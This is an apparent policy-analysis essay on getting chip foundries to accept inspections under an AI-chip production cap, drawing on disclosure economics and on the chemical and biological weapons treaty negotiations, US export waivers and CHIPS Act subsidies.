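In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed how silence can reveal what someone is hiding. If sellers know the quality of their products and can prove it at no cost, those with the best products will do so, because buyers would otherwise assume the products were average. Buyers then expect less of the remaining sellers, so the best of those also provide proof. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only the worst seller stays silent, because it has nothing to gain from proof.

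Suppose ten fabs have made different numbers of undeclared AI dies: none, 10,000, 20,000 and so on up to 90,000. Each fab can open its books, which show the true number, or refuse. If a fab opens its books, the verifier deducts its undeclared dies from its next production quota. If it refuses, the verifier deducts the average number of undeclared dies among all the fabs that refuse.

If they all refuse, each loses 45,000 dies of quota, so the five fabs with 40,000 or fewer would do better to open their books. The average for the other five is 70,000, so refusing would now lose each of them that much, and the fabs with 50,000 and 60,000 open their books too. The fabs with 70,000 and then 80,000 follow for the same reason. Only the worst offender still refuses, so the verifier knows that it has the most to hide.

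The argument fails if an honest fab loses more by disclosing than by refusing. Suppose that opening the books also exposes secrets worth as much to each fab as 60,000 dies of quota. An honest fab would then lose the equivalent of 60,000 dies by disclosing and only 45,000 by refusing. It refuses, as do all the others, so the verifier learns nothing from a refusal.

Managed access partly restores the argument by reducing the commercial harm of disclosure. If it cuts that harm to the equivalent of 12,000 dies, the four fabs with 30,000 or fewer disclose first, followed by the fabs with 40,000 and 50,000, and then the one with 60,000. The fab with 70,000 refuses, because it would lose the equivalent of 82,000 dies by disclosing and 80,000 by refusing. Seven fabs have then disclosed, and the three that refuse are the worst offenders.

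Unraveling also requires that a firm be free to disclose, so an agreement would have to lift the barriers in customers' contracts and export laws before inspectors could conclude anything from a refusal.

### How chemical companies came to accept inspections

American chemical companies had not always favoured arms control. Part of the industry lobbied successfully against Senate approval of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons. Public anger over napalm and Agent Orange in Vietnam later persuaded manufacturers that military work could damage their reputations.

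The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90 percent of American chemical production capacity, began supporting a global ban on chemical weapons in 1978. The Office of Technology Assessment gives three reasons: the companies no longer made the weapons, so a ban would cost them no sales; they expected to get a better treaty by helping to write it; and opposing it would have looked terrible.

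Chemical industry representatives met regularly with negotiators in Geneva and helped shape the rules for inspecting commercial plants. The draft treaty concentrated inspections on plants making certain dual-use chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. In June 1991 the American association and its foreign counterparts proposed widening this to random inspections of any plant capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients, provided the rules protected business secrets. This would spread the burden and make it harder for a state to cheat by using an ordinary plant.

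The negotiators widened the inspections, but less than the industry had proposed. The US government had at first favoured the idea, then worried that it would expose sensitive military sites. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, American negotiators often stressed business secrets, but protecting national-security information was a much greater problem in the talks.

In return for its support, the industry wanted to report production in broad ranges and to have the government protect its data from public requests. The law firm Pillsbury Madison & Sutro told clients in 1997 that stronger protection for confidential business information had been a concession during ratification. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* records that the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 that April.

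### Why the biological protocol failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations, investigations of suspected violations and routine visits to declared sites.

The US drug industry opposed only part of this. In August 2000 its trade association, PhRMA, and the Federation of American Scientists set out their common ground in a joint paper, *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues). Both accepted annual declarations, challenge investigations and managed access. They disagreed about visits to sites that nobody had accused of anything. The Federation considered these visits essential, while PhRMA thought they were not worth the risk to the industry's secrets and reputation.

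The industry named conditions that would ease its concerns. It wanted site managers, rather than government officials, to decide what to cover. It also wanted companies to help prepare and approve declarations about their own plants, and to be able to comment on proposed inspectors. A firm that only wanted to block inspections would have had little reason to be so specific, although meeting these conditions would not have removed the industry's objection to routine visits.

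The industry feared that an inspector might carry away some of a bacterial strain, since a single strain can embody much of a company's investment. Roberts (2003), in *Arms Control without Arms Control*, a defence of the eventual American decision, warned that a company could lose years of research if someone secretly took a swipe sample from a laboratory bench. The industry also feared that a mere visit might make customers think a company was under suspicion. A badly handled Russian visit to a Pfizer plant in Indiana in 1994 had already made it warier.

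Tucker (1998), in *Strengthening the BWC*, reports that the US departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce wanted less intrusive inspections, partly to protect American biodefence and other military programmes, while the National Security Council wanted more intrusive ones. The deadlock kept the United States from taking an active part in the first three years of talks.

On 25 July 2001 American negotiator Donald Mahley rejected the draft Biological Weapons Protocol. The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives business secrets as one reason among several. Mahley argued that even a plant's total capacity could reveal the size of its market and its potential profit. Companies would have to use the draft's protections extensively. Rivals or hostile governments could then treat that caution as a sign of guilt, and a company could refute the accusation only by giving up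 the secret.

But Mahley's main argument was that inspections would not work. Thousands or tens of thousands of American sites might be relevant, and almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons work. Mahley said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce accurate and complete information. So secrecy did not have to be very valuable to outweigh the benefits of inspections.

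### What the trial inspections found

Both sides cited trial inspections. According to Roberts, the United States held mock inspections between 1994 and 1996 at vaccine plants, university laboratories and biodefence sites. When a site tried to protect its data, the inspectors often became more suspicious, and they left legal sites with less confidence than before the visit.

Rosenberg, in *Allergic Reaction* (2001), counts 12 trial visits that other countries reported during the negotiations, six of which included foreign participants or observers. The countries concluded from all 12 that routine visits would increase confidence in compliance and that sites could protect confidential information. Rosenberg had helped write the joint paper with the drug industry and strongly supported the protocol.

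Roberts dismissed the British and Dutch trials because their organizers had not published their methods and might have picked participants who would give the desired answer. The criticism is fair, but outsiders could not check the American trials properly either. Rosenberg notes that the United States gave the negotiators no official reports of trials that tested the protocol's provisions. The American teams also judged success by whether a visit could prove or rule out a treaty violation, whereas supporters of the protocol hoped only to make cheating harder.

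Rosenberg accuses American officials of encouraging the industry's complaints and using them to hide other concerns. Some evidence supports this. Mahley told Congress in September 2000 that chemical inspections had shown that confidential information could be protected. European drug companies, often part of the same multinationals as American ones, had cooperated with governments that supported the protocol. Rosenberg also points out that American negotiators obtained exemptions and limits on access, and that officials then called the draft too weak.

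None of this proves that the companies were insincere, since the draft still included the routine visits they had consistently opposed. But the evidence does suggest that a verifier should ask who is making a secrecy claim. If a government says inspections would ruin its chipmakers, the verifier should hear from the chipmakers directly.

### Which case foundries resemble

Mahley cared most about whether inspections would be useful, and in that respect foundries resemble chemical companies. Advanced fabs are large, expensive and few in number, and inspectors can count what they make, so an objection that inspections are useless would be much weaker for a fab than for a biological laboratory.

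Foundries' secrets are closer in value to those of drug companies. According to Roberts, a new drug takes an average of over $500 million and 15 years of work to develop, and Samsung spent more than $1 billion on the memory process that leaked to CXMT. But a fab has nothing like a bacterial strain, which a visitor could pick up on a swab and grow elsewhere.

Chemical companies had stopped making the weapons that the treaty banned, and drug companies did not make biological weapons. But AI processors are among TSMC's most valuable products, so a production cap would directly reduce its sales. A foundry might therefore complain about secrecy when it really objects to the cap. Negotiators could distinguish the two objections by asking what access the foundry would accept if the cap were well above its planned output.

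The chemical convention may also be a misleading model. Dando and Whitby (2025) report that Mahley, looking back in 2010, worried that many people had treated it as a model for the biological protocol. Fabs would probably need far more frequent inspections than chemical plants.

Foundries could still follow the chemical industry's example. It began supporting a ban 15 years before governments signed the treaty, and its experts worked on the details. Industry experts were also willing to plan further trials after the biological protocol failed. The American think tank CSIS (2004) published plans for trial inspections, written by a group that included Will Carpenter, a former Monsanto scientist who had represented the chemical industry in the earlier talks. A trial in a working fab, with observers from both sides and methods agreed in advance, would give better evidence than either side had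 in 2001.

### The waivers for fabs in China

Foundries have already accepted some government scrutiny in exchange for something they needed. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix have fabs in China that depend on American machines, parts and materials. After the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, they needed permission to keep those fabs supplied.

Hawkins and Lee (2025) report in *U.S. pulls TSMC's waiver for China shipments of chip supplies* that the Biden administration gave the three companies indefinite waivers in return for meeting security requirements and disclosing certain information to the US government. The waivers used a status called "validated end user", whose published rules require an applicant to list the controlled items it wants, explain how it will use them and agree to on-site reviews by American officials.

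The companies have not published what they disclosed, so the bargain does not show that they would reveal yields or recipes. TSMC also had relatively little at stake, because its Nanjing site used processes no more advanced than 16 nanometres and had about 3 percent of the company's capacity. But the companies did accept, at least on paper, that a foreign government could check fabs in China.

In 2025 the United States withdrew all three waivers, effective 31 December. The Commerce Department said it was closing "export control loopholes" that put American companies at a disadvantage. It did not accuse the three companies of breaking their terms. Suppliers would need individual licences, which meant about 1,000 more applications a year for Samsung and SK Hynix alone.

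Annual licences replaced the waivers before most of that paperwork became necessary. Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly received approval in December 2025 for equipment shipments during 2026, and TSMC announced a similar licence for Nanjing on 1 January. American officials had discussed a plan in September 2025 that would require the companies to specify in advance the quantities of restricted goods they needed for the year. Washington would get more detail about each fab's plans, and the companies would get approval for a shorter period than the waivers had given them.

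A foundry could conclude that a government may keep its information and take back the reward. A treaty could limit what the foundry would lose in that case by having the two sides exchange information and rewards in stages. For example, the foundry might open its records each month only while its export permission remained valid, and the records could stay on site.

### The subsidy applications

The CHIPS Act of 2022 offered $39 billion in subsidies for chip production in the United States. Companies that wanted a share had to show the Commerce Department that their projects were financially sound. In guidance published in March 2023, the department asked for detailed financial models, with figures for each fab's capacity, use of that capacity, expected wafer yields, prices and costs, including materials and labour. Applicants seeking more than $150 million also had to agree to share part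 of any profits above their forecasts.

The application's questions were closer to a verifier's than those in the 2021 request for information, which had not asked for yields. South Korea's government and chipmakers objected that the application could expose trade secrets. Park Jung-ho, then joint chief executive of SK Hynix, complained that the process was too demanding. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said some of the conditions were unacceptable and he hoped to negotiate.

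All three companies nevertheless received subsidies. In late 2024 the department finalized awards of up to $6.6 billion for TSMC, $4.7 billion for Samsung and $458 million for SK Hynix. The companies have not disclosed what data they supplied or whether the department relaxed its questions, so the public record does not show which secrets they gave up.

The outcome suggests that at least some of the objections were negotiable, but they may still have been sincere, because a subsidy can compensate a firm for a real risk. In the earlier example, a leak costs a foundry $2 billion. If inspections created a 2 percent chance of such a leak each year, the expected loss would be $40 million a year. Samsung's award was more than 100 times that amount, but it also had to help pay for new fabs in Texas, so it does not measure what Samsung charged for its data.

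A treaty could also offer market access in exchange for inspection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes letting countries import advanced AI chips only if they accept international oversight. That would give chip buyers a reason to consent, but foundries need customers and machines. Members could therefore also agree to buy AI processors only from inspected fabs. TSMC would then risk losing most of its market if it refused inspection. SMIC sells mainly within China, so it would have less to lose, and it would still fear that inspections would help American sanctions. Access to restricted lithography machines would be a stronger inducement for SMIC, but offering it would defeat the purpose of current export controls.

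### Inspecting every rival

A foundry may accept a burden more readily if its competitors bear it too. If Samsung had to admit inspectors and TSMC did not, customers worried about leaks might move their orders to TSMC. Inspecting both would remove that reason to switch. The chemical industry's 1991 proposal followed similar reasoning.

Reciprocity has to work in practice. The United States was late in declaring its commercial chemical plants, so inspectors could not visit them. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, reports that European countries received nearly 60 percent of the industry inspections in 1998, and that their governments protested. Treaty members then insisted that inspectors make first visits to American plants before returning to plants elsewhere. An agreement on chips could delay inspections until every listed fab was ready, and suspend them everywhere if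 one country shut inspectors out.

The parties would also have to agree on what counts as equal treatment. Tucker describes a dispute over this in the biological weapons talks. Sweden proposed 50 random visits a year, divided equally among five groups of countries. Developing countries wanted the number of visits to depend on how many sites each country had declared, which would have sent most inspectors to the West.

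Suppose an agreement covers 12 fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States and four in China, with 48 visits a year. If each side receives 24 visits, inspectors go to each Chinese fab six times and each of the others twice. If every fab receives three visits, the Chinese side receives 12 and the other side 36. Equal visits per fab are better for finding cheating, since a diversion is then equally likely to be detected at any fab.

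Companies that accept the same inspections do not all face the same risk. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that many foreign chemical companies used older, widely known processes, so inspectors could learn less of value from them than from American firms. TSMC is in a position similar to that of the American firms. An inspector who saw one critical setting at TSMC might help SMIC, while TSMC would probably learn little from a setting used at SMIC. Reciprocity would therefore reassure Samsung about TSMC more than it would reassure TSMC about SMIC, and TSMC would still need stronger protection for its recipes.
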